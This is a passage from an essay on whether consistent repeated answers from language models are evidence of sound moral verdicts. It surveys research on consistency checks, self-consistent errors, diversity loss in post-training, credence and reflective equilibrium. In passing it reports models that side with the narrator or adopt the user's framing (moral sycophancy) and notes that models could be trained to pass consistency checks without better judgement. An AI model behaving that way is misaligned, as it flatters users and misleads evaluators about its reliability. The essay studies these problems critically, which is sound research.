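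Some of that mismatch was unavoidable. The models saw only descriptions of the patients, and two people can react differently to the same pair. A simple classifier trained on the same choices predicted them about as well as the best language model (66.6% against 65.8%). Even so, in a separate experiment with cases known to divide people, untrained models often settled on the patient most people did not choose. Their low entropy reflected consistent priorities that differed from the majority's.

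Dickerson and colleagues defend comparing repeated answers from one model with single answers from many people. They argue that when many users consult one system, its answers should reflect the range of views in the population. That is a reasonable aim for a system meant to represent the public, but disagreement between people is a poor measure of how unsure any one of them is. If half of parents firmly approve of secret reading and half firmly oppose it, parents are evenly split but none of them is unsure. A model that always gives the same verdict would then resemble each parent more closely than one that answers at random.

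### Do verdicts on related cases contradict each other?

Comparing a model's verdicts on related cases can reveal errors even when no one knows the right answer. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) develops this approach for tasks where people can't judge individual answers. For example, if a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup but a lower chance of getting through the group stage, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, although we can't tell which.

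In general, the researcher finds questions whose true answers must be related in a known way, then checks whether the model's answers are related in that way. Fluri and colleagues applied such checks to Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns doesn't change who is winning, provided castling is impossible. Leela's evaluations, on a scale from −1 to 1, differed by more than 0.1 in 6.1% of 200,000 such tests and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. The researchers also found that GPT-3.5 Turbo was sometimes more likely to grant bail when the suspect had committed more crimes.

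A similar check for the parent could use the strength of the evidence. If secret reading is permissible when there is only a vague worry, it should also be permissible when the teenager has written about self-harm. Suppose a model answers "permissible" 90% of the time for the vague worry but only 10% of the time for the written evidence. Each set of answers has an entropy of just 0.47 bits. If each case has one right verdict, there are three ways to assign the verdicts without breaking the rule:

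| Right verdict, vague worry | Right verdict, written evidence | Wrong answers, vague worry | Wrong answers, written evidence | Wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissible | Permissible | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Wrong | Permissible | 90% | 90% | 90% |

At least half of the model's answers are therefore wrong, whichever verdicts are right. If we looked at each case separately, we could conclude only that at least 10% are wrong. The check detects consistent errors, which entropy misses.

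Its conclusion is only as strong as the rule linking the cases. Someone might argue that written evidence calls for a doctor, and that a parent who reads the messages in secret would make things worse. A check based on negation avoids this problem, because the same act can't be both permissible and wrong in the same circumstances. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* uses this kind of check, asking about an action and its negation.

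Free-text answers are harder to check. *Incoherent by Design?* asked three fairly small models three related questions about each scenario, all from the standpoint of one ethical theory, such as utilitarianism. Software and human annotators translated the answers into formal logic, and up to 78% of the pairs they compared contained a contradiction, depending on the theory and the scenario. That figure is hard to interpret because the questions raised slightly different moral tensions, which may have justified some of the differences, and because translating a casual "always" into a strict universal rule can create a contradiction that was not in the original answers.

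### Can a model rank moral wrongs?

If one act is worse than a second, and the second is worse than a third, the first should be worse than the third. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested five models for this property, called transitivity, in *Do large language models rank moral values?* They paired examples of seven kinds of wrong, including physical harm, disloyalty and unfairness, and asked each model which example was worse in each of the 21 pairs. They used six sets of examples and presented each pair in both orders, which gave 60 sets of choices across the five models.

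In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's favoured choices fitted a single ranking of the seven wrongs. Random choices would do so in only about one set in 400. Only eight sets, six of them from GPT-5.2, met a stricter standard, in which the model favoured the higher-ranked wrong with at least 90% probability on every pair. DeepSeek V3.2 never met this standard, though its favoured choices fitted a single ranking in nine of its 12 sets. A model's favoured choices can therefore fit a consistent ranking even when its answers to the same question are quite divided.

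Reversing the order of presentation in the pairs changed the ranking, or the pattern of transitivity violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven wrongs, but second from last when the pairs were reversed. Its choices were transitive both times, so testing transitivity in only one order would have missed this effect.

Averaging also hid the instability. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all its sets, four of the five models had a clear ranking, which put physical harm as the worst wrong and resembled the rankings of most people in an earlier study. Yet no individual set produced the same ranking as its model's average. The researchers ran the models without reasoning because they needed the probabilities of the first token, and models that reason first might do better.

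### What a contradiction can show

A contradiction shows that something is wrong, but finding none doesn't show that the verdicts are right. A model would pass both checks for the parent's case if its answers always allowed parents to read anything at any time, or if they never allowed parents to read anything. Developers could also train a model to pass such checks without improving its moral judgement.

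Fluri and colleagues assume that a true answer exists even though nobody knows it, and not everyone accepts this about morality. Error theorists hold that every moral verdict is untrue, so for them a contradiction reveals no additional error. A contradiction matters more on Blackburn's account, because a moral opinion should survive improvements, and greater coherence is one of them. On any of these views, a parent can't follow advice both to read the messages and to leave them alone.

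Contradictions could also partly replace the factual test of entropy. A researcher could put many pairs of related cases to a model and calculate how often a pair with contradictory majority verdicts has higher average entropy than a pair without them. This would be an AUROC with contradictions in place of wrong answers. A high value would show that entropy helps to find incoherent verdicts, but not whether it helps to find verdicts that are wrong yet consistent with one another.

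## What a low-entropy moral verdict shows

Suppose a model answers the parent's question fifty times and says "permissible" in 49 of the answers, giving a verdict entropy of 0.14 bits. A model can repeat a verdict for several reasons, only some of which concern the merits of the case, so the parent can't conclude from the low entropy alone that the verdict is right.

A moral verdict may have low entropy because the case is one-sided. If the prompt mentions that the teenager wrote a farewell note this evening, many lines of reasoning will lead to "permissible". The model may also be repeating an opinion that was common in its training text, as it would repeat a popular belief about history. Post-training may have narrowed its answers to all kinds of questions. Or the words "teenager" and "self-harm" may trigger a stock reply that ignores the other details.

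Changing the case can show whether the verdict is a stock reply. If we replace the fear of self-harm with mere curiosity and the model still answers "permissible" 49 times out of 50, the danger to the teenager probably didn't produce the agreement. It is harder to tell whether the agreement comes from strong reasons or from a common opinion, because people often hold an opinion for good reasons and the training text contains both the opinion and the reasons.

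### Errors that models repeat

Questions with known answers show how consistently a model can repeat a mistake. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how well semantic entropy separates right answers from wrong ones on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The AUROC was 0.58 for Qwen2-7B and between 0.55 and 0.60 for the four models they compared. The average was 0.79 in Farquhar and colleagues' tests on ordinary factual questions.

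Cho and colleagues explain that the models state these misconceptions confidently, so the spread of their answers reflects what they believe, true or not. All four models are small, and two belong to the GPT-2 family of 2019, so the exact figures may not hold for current models.

The models' internal activations contained more information than their answers. A classifier that used the activations to tell right answers from wrong ones reached 0.94 for Qwen2-7B. But training such a classifier requires labelled answers, and contested moral verdicts have no agreed labels. Classifiers trained only on TruthfulQA averaged between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other sets of factual questions, and a classifier trained on uncontested moral verdicts might fail in the same way on contested ones.

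Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested nine models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters on trivia and science questions. They drew 15 samples per question at temperature 0.5 and called an error self-consistent if all 15 samples and the greedy answer gave the same wrong answer. As the models got larger, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. When a larger model is wrong, it is more likely to give the same wrong answer every time.

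Semantic entropy detected the varying errors well (AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92) but the self-consistent ones poorly (0.36 to 0.54). The low scores follow almost directly from the definition, since an error that every sample repeats has an entropy of about zero, and no correct answer can have lower entropy. The finding about model size is more informative. Tan and colleagues leave the cause open, suggesting either misconceptions in the training data or biases from supervised training.

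These errors also tended to differ between models. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Comparing a model's answers with a second model's could therefore reveal many of these errors, although the frontier models discussed in the section on voting seemed to share more of theirs.

Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, looked only at questions on which all of a model's sampled answers had the same meaning. The table shows how often those unanimous answers were right:

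| Model | Chinese factual questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 55.8% | 75.1% |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B | 77.0% | 85.9% |

The entropy was zero in every case, but the chance of a right answer ranged from a little over half to about six in seven. To interpret a score of zero, we need to know how often the model gets that kind of question right, and nobody knows this for contested moral cases. Ma and colleagues also built a score from the models' raw logits. Among the unanimous answers, this score separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than chance (AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.67).

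A model can repeat an error when it is able to give the right answer. *HACK* took factual questions that a model answered correctly when asked directly, then varied the prompt in natural ways until the model got some of them wrong. The model gave between 9% and 43% of those wrong answers with high certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty. By analogy, a parent might get "permissible" every time from one wording of a moral question and never learn that another wording produces "wrong" every time.

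### How post-training narrows answers

Some developers release versions of a model from before and after post-training, which lets researchers compare them. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, measured how often all of a model's sampled answers to a factual question fell into one group. For Qwen3-14B, this happened on 1.0% of questions before post-training and 28.5% after it. The rate after post-training was only 5.5% for Llama 3.2 3B and 1.0% for Mistral 7B.

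The grouping rule also mattered. Liu tested 790 TruthfulQA questions and found that all ten answers matched on 40% of them when grouped by shared pairs of words, and on 79% when grouped by a numerical measure of meaning. Raising the sampling temperature from 1 to 1.5 reduced the first figure only to 38%.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the loss of diversity through each stage of training. They used the 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, whose developers published the intermediate models, and drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks. To measure diversity, they converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and averaged the distances between these lists.

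The finished reasoning model kept 38% of the original model's diversity, and the finished non-reasoning model kept 34%. Versions that skipped the usual stages and went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93%. The reasoning model lost most of its diversity while learning to imitate worked answers from two other models. The non-reasoning model learned from a broader mix of examples and lost less at that stage but more in the next, when it learned from pairs of better and worse answers. Liu, by contrast, attributes the narrowing mainly to this kind of preference training. The stage at which answers narrow therefore seems to depend on the training data and method.

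Turning off the reasoning did not restore the diversity, so a researcher can't assume that asking for an immediate verdict will reveal alternatives that the reasoning had hidden.

One of the 15 tasks used PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested topics. The reasoning model's diversity on PRISM fell by 78%, but disagreement between its verdicts may not have fallen by the same amount, because two long answers can discuss the same considerations in similar language and still reach opposite conclusions. When Karouzos and colleagues used a separate model to check for contradictions, the reasoning model's answers still contradicted each other more than they agreed. The researchers could not tell whether this reflected a real range of views or incoherence.

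A model's answers can also become less varied because it makes fewer mistakes. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues compared the loss of diversity among all answers with the loss among correct ones. On a test of following precise instructions, 83.4% of the loss remained when only correct answers were counted, but on one set of programming problems only 38% did. Nobody can make this comparison for the parent's question, because it requires knowing which answers are wrong.

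Post-training may reduce variety more in larger models. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families wrote less varied stories after post-training, and the larger post-trained models mostly had the least variety. Moral verdicts may not follow the same pattern, but if a large post-trained model's answers are uniform in general, a unanimous moral verdict from it is less surprising.

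Safety measures can also add stock replies. Liu cites audits of commercial models in which safety filters produced the same refusal every time. If we count refusal as a verdict, ten refusals to discuss the teenager have an entropy of zero, although none contains a judgment of the case.

### Steadier verdicts without better judgement

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet of Google DeepMind trained a model to argue well about moral questions, hoping that better arguments would lead to better judgements. They collected 156 dilemmas from four novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Crime and Punishment*, and used a logic program to check that each contained two duties nobody could fulfil together.

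A small model, Gemma 4 4B, wrote eight arguments for each dilemma from the standpoint of an assigned ethical theory. It then compared its own arguments in pairs, in both orders, and the training rewarded those that won. On arguments written by people, the same model agreed with human ratings in 78.5% of the pairs for which it gave the same judgement in both orders. The researchers then tested the trained model on moral questions from three existing benchmarks:

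| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places (680 ambiguous scenarios) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Indirect replies to people asking for advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with the narrator, whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Chooses the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive, using "must" and "should" more often and "because" less often. Its verdicts also depended less on the order of the options. But it sided with the narrator (moral sycophancy) almost as often as before and accepted the user's framing more often. It also did worse on the fables, the only one of these measures with an accepted right answer.

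The researchers made the original model even more consistent without any training by adding four selected examples to the prompt. The rate of changed verdicts fell to 2.1% and moral sycophancy fell to 26.8%, but the model then accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of posts. The researchers suggest that a model under pressure to reach a verdict may take its premises from the prompt because they are the easiest to find. If so, the parent would get firm advice that relies too heavily on their own account of the teenager.

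These results come from one small model, trained once for each set-up, although two variations of the training showed the same pattern. The figures for indirect replies and accepted framing are less certain than the others because the model scored its own replies on both measures. When a larger Gemma model scored the same replies, the rate of accepted framing for the original model was 54.3% instead of 5.2%. The larger model's scores also showed that indirect replies fell after training (by 10.6 percentage points) and accepted framing rose (by 4.3), so the direction of these changes is more reliable than their size.

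The experiment measured whether verdicts stayed the same when the options changed places, not verdict entropy over repeated samples. A model that always picks the first option, like the imaginary Model A earlier, has zero entropy but fails this test every time. Some verdicts may also have changed by chance, because the researchers sampled at temperature 0.7. A model that split its answers 92 to 8 on every scenario, whatever the order, would give different verdicts in about 15% of pairs. The training may therefore have lowered the entropy too, but the experiment doesn't separate this from the effect of order.

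### How much a near-unanimous verdict should change our minds

The value of agreement as evidence depends on how often it also occurs when a verdict is poorly supported. Suppose the parent starts with some credence that the model's verdict is well supported, meaning that the best reasons favour it. Bayes' rule says how a near-unanimous set of answers should change the odds:

new odds = old odds × P(near-unanimity, if well supported) / P(near-unanimity, if poorly supported)

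The fraction is the likelihood ratio. If it is 1, near-unanimity gives the parent no evidence about the verdict's support. The figures below are illustrative. In each row, the parent starts with a credence of 50%, or odds of 1 to 1.

| Near-unanimous if well supported | Near-unanimous if poorly supported | Likelihood ratio | New credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 4.00 | 80% |
| 80% | 60% | 1.33 | 57% |
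| 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% |

Near-unanimity is clearly more common among well-supported verdicts in the middle row, but seeing it raises the parent's credence only from 50% to 57%. Common opinions and stock replies weaken the evidence by making poorly supported verdicts unanimous more often. The last row shows what could happen if post-training made almost every verdict near-unanimous.

Drawing more samples does not solve this problem, because all the samples share the model's biases. Someone who treated ten batches of fifty answers as independent evidence, and multiplied the odds by 1.33 for each batch, would wrongly arrive at a credence of 95%.

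Nobody has measured these probabilities for contested moral verdicts, since that would require knowing which verdicts are well supported. Uncontested cases are a poor substitute because a capable model gives too few bad verdicts on them to estimate the second probability.

### The case for treating consistency as evidence

A considered moral view should be fairly stable. If an adviser told the parent at noon to read the messages and at one o'clock to leave them alone, with no new information or argument, the parent would have good reason to doubt that the adviser had thought it through. Rehren notes in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* that people often regard stability as a signature feature of moral judgement.

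People's moral judgments aren't always consistent. *How Stable Are Moral Judgments?* (2022) reports a study in which participants rated the same sacrificial dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.66. On average, 49% of ratings changed at least slightly, and in 14% of cases a participant made a judgement on one occasion but not on the other. The researchers tested three possible explanations for the instability and found no evidence for any of them. A model that gives the same verdict 49 times out of 50 therefore seems steadier than many people.

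Researchers can also test consistency without an answer key. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 studies of language models' moral competence. Three quarters of the studies compared the models' verdicts with reference answers, 41% tested consistency, and only 15% checked whether the verdicts were within reasonable bounds. Snoswell and colleagues recommend relying less on reference answers and more on reasonableness and consistency, because reasonable people disagree about many moral questions.

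The most developed philosophical argument for taking consistency seriously comes from reflective equilibrium, a method John Rawls proposed for working out what to believe about morality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, it is the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. We start with considered judgements, those we make when we are calm and well informed and have nothing to gain from the answer. We then look for principles that fit and explain them, and revise judgements and principles until they agree. In the wide version, which most philosophers prefer, we also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories about people and society.

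Rawls thought that in seeking reflective equilibrium we could leave out judgements we make with hesitation or little confidence. A supporter of consistency scores could treat high entropy as the model's version of hesitation and keep only the low-entropy verdicts. Most philosophers also interpret reflective equilibrium as a form of coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by supporting one another. If coherence justifies beliefs, a model whose verdicts agree seems to have at least some of what justification requires.

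Repeated answers are weaker evidence than that argument implies. Confidence only qualifies a judgement for the process, and some philosophers think even this test excludes too much. For example, a person may be unsure about equality and later discover good principles that support it. A person can also be well informed, calm, disinterested and confident, and still be badly wrong. Rawls therefore treated even firm convictions as open to revision.

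Reflective equilibrium requires coherence among different beliefs. An earlier encyclopedia entry with the same title, *Reflective Equilibrium*, describes consistency as a weak requirement and adds that some beliefs must support or explain others. Fifty answers of "permissible" are consistent, but none explains another. The earlier entry also says that an equilibrium may be unstable, because new considerations may lead us to change it. A verdict that never changes might therefore show only that the model has not responded to anything new.

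Norman Daniels argued that background theories should rest partly on judgements other than the ones that already support our moral principles. Otherwise we count the same judgements twice, and the theory adds no independent support. Treating each repeated sample from a model as a separate reason to accept its verdict is a similar mistake.

The comparison with human stability has a similar weakness. Between the two ratings, a participant lived through about a week of conversations, moods and events that might have changed their mind. Across fifty new conversations with a model, only the random sampling varies. A verdict that stayed the same after the model had considered the best objections to it would be more impressive, provided the model could also change its verdict when an objection was good.

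In a test closer to reflective equilibrium, the researcher would first ask the model which principle supports the secret reading. If it answers that parents may override privacy to prevent serious harm, the researcher could apply that principle to a diary, a therapist's notes or an adult daughter's messages. If the model's verdict on one of these cases conflicts with the principle, it would have to revise one of them, and the researcher could examine its reasons. The researcher could also supply evidence about whether secret monitoring prevents self-harm and see whether this changes the verdict.

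There is some evidence that models would struggle with such a test. *Virtue Semantics* reports that Llama 3, Gemini and GPT-4 models were all inconsistent to some degree when ranking virtues by importance under several methods. Even the most consistent model's stated ranking did not fully match its choices in simple dilemmas where virtues conflicted. These are older models, but the result shows why a consistent answer to one kind of question doesn't establish that a model's principles and judgements are consistent with each other.

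Passing the test would be better evidence than repetition, but not proof. A model could reach a coherent position by ignoring inconvenient considerations, and two incompatible moral outlooks might each be coherent.

### The frequency of a verdict and the model's credence

If 98% of a model's answers are "permissible", 98% is the frequency of that verdict. To say that the model is 98% confident is a different claim, about its credence. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes how researchers infer a model's credence from the frequency of its answers. If a model names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 trials, they conclude that its credence is about 95%.

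Keeling and Street think language models plausibly have credences, but consider the current evidence inconclusive. They argue that even if models do have credences, the usual ways of measuring them may be unreliable. They find no clear mechanism to guarantee that a model's credences appear in the distribution of its answers.

The relation depends on how a model turns a credence into an answer. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 that the secret reading is permissible. Three ways of answering would give very different results:

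| Way of answering | Fifty answers | Verdict entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Always give the more probable verdict | 50 "permissible" | 0 |
| Give each verdict as often as its credence | 30 "permissible", 20 "wrong" | 0.97 |
| Say "undecided" unless the credence is above 0.9 | 50 "undecided" | 0 |

The first way of answering makes sense for someone who must choose between two verdicts, because the more probable one is always the better choice. If a model answers this way, a unanimous "permissible" is compatible with any credence above 0.5. We could infer the model's credence from the frequency of its verdicts only if we knew that it answered in the second way, and training that rewards decisive answers may push it towards the first.

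The frequency of a verdict also depends on the sampling temperature. A model that gives a one-word verdict 75% of the time at temperature 1 gives it 90% of the time at 0.5 (see the section on temperature). Changing the temperature gives the model no new reason to believe anything, so at most one of these frequencies can equal its credence.

A model that answers consistently can also place significant weight on other answers. In *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023) tested models on questions with more than one correct answer and found that this was usually true of models that answered consistently across contexts. They take this as evidence that a model can compute several possible answers internally while giving the same one each time.

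A credence should also influence what someone does when a mistake would have serious consequences. An adviser who is 60% sure that secret reading is permissible might suggest talking to the teenager first, while one who is 99% sure might not. Researchers could therefore vary how serious the consequences would be, for instance by saying that the teenager would leave home if they found out, and check whether the model becomes more cautious. Repeating one question with the same stakes can't show whether it does.

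### What low and high scores support

For the parent whose model says "permissible" 49 times out of 50, the score supports some conclusions much better than others:

| Claim | Does the low score support it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The next answer to the same prompt, at the same settings, will probably be "permissible" | Yes | The 95% interval for that verdict's share starts at 89% |
| The verdict will survive a rewording | Weakly | In the Reddit study, rewrites changed some verdicts that had almost no spread |
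| The model has a high credence in the verdict | Weakly | A credence just above 0.5 can produce the same answers |
| Most people would agree | No | Models often answer firmly where people are divided |
| The verdict is morally correct | No, without separate evidence that agreement is rarer among poorly supported verdicts | A common opinion, post-training or a stock reply can also produce agreement |

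High entropy means that the verdict in any single answer depends partly on chance. If the model says "permissible" in 55% of its answers and "wrong" in 45%, a parent who asks once could easily have received the opposite advice. If exactly one verdict is right, at least 45% of the answers are wrong.

A model's answers may be divided because the prompt omits the teenager's age, the temperature is high, or the grouping rule separates answers that recommend the same action. The division therefore doesn't show that the considerations are evenly balanced, that both choices are permissible, or that people disagree. Researchers can check the prompt, temperature and grouping rule before they attribute the division to the moral question itself.

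Once those checks are done, high entropy can be stronger evidence than low entropy. In the middle row of the likelihood-ratio table, the answers fall short of near-unanimity 20% of the time when the verdict is well supported and 40% of the time when it is poorly supported. A divided result therefore halves the odds that the majority verdict is well supported, lowering a credence of 50% to 33%. It also halves the odds in the last row, where the rates are 5% and 10%, even though near-unanimity there is almost worthless as evidence. These results hold only if answers really do divide more often when the verdict is poorly supported, which nobody has shown for contested moral questions.

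A parent who gets divided answers can still learn from the reasons on each side. If the "permissible" answers are based on an immediate danger and the "wrong" answers on a vague worry, the parent may know which is the case. If the answers are based on the same facts but differ on how much privacy matters, the parent will have to judge that for themselves.
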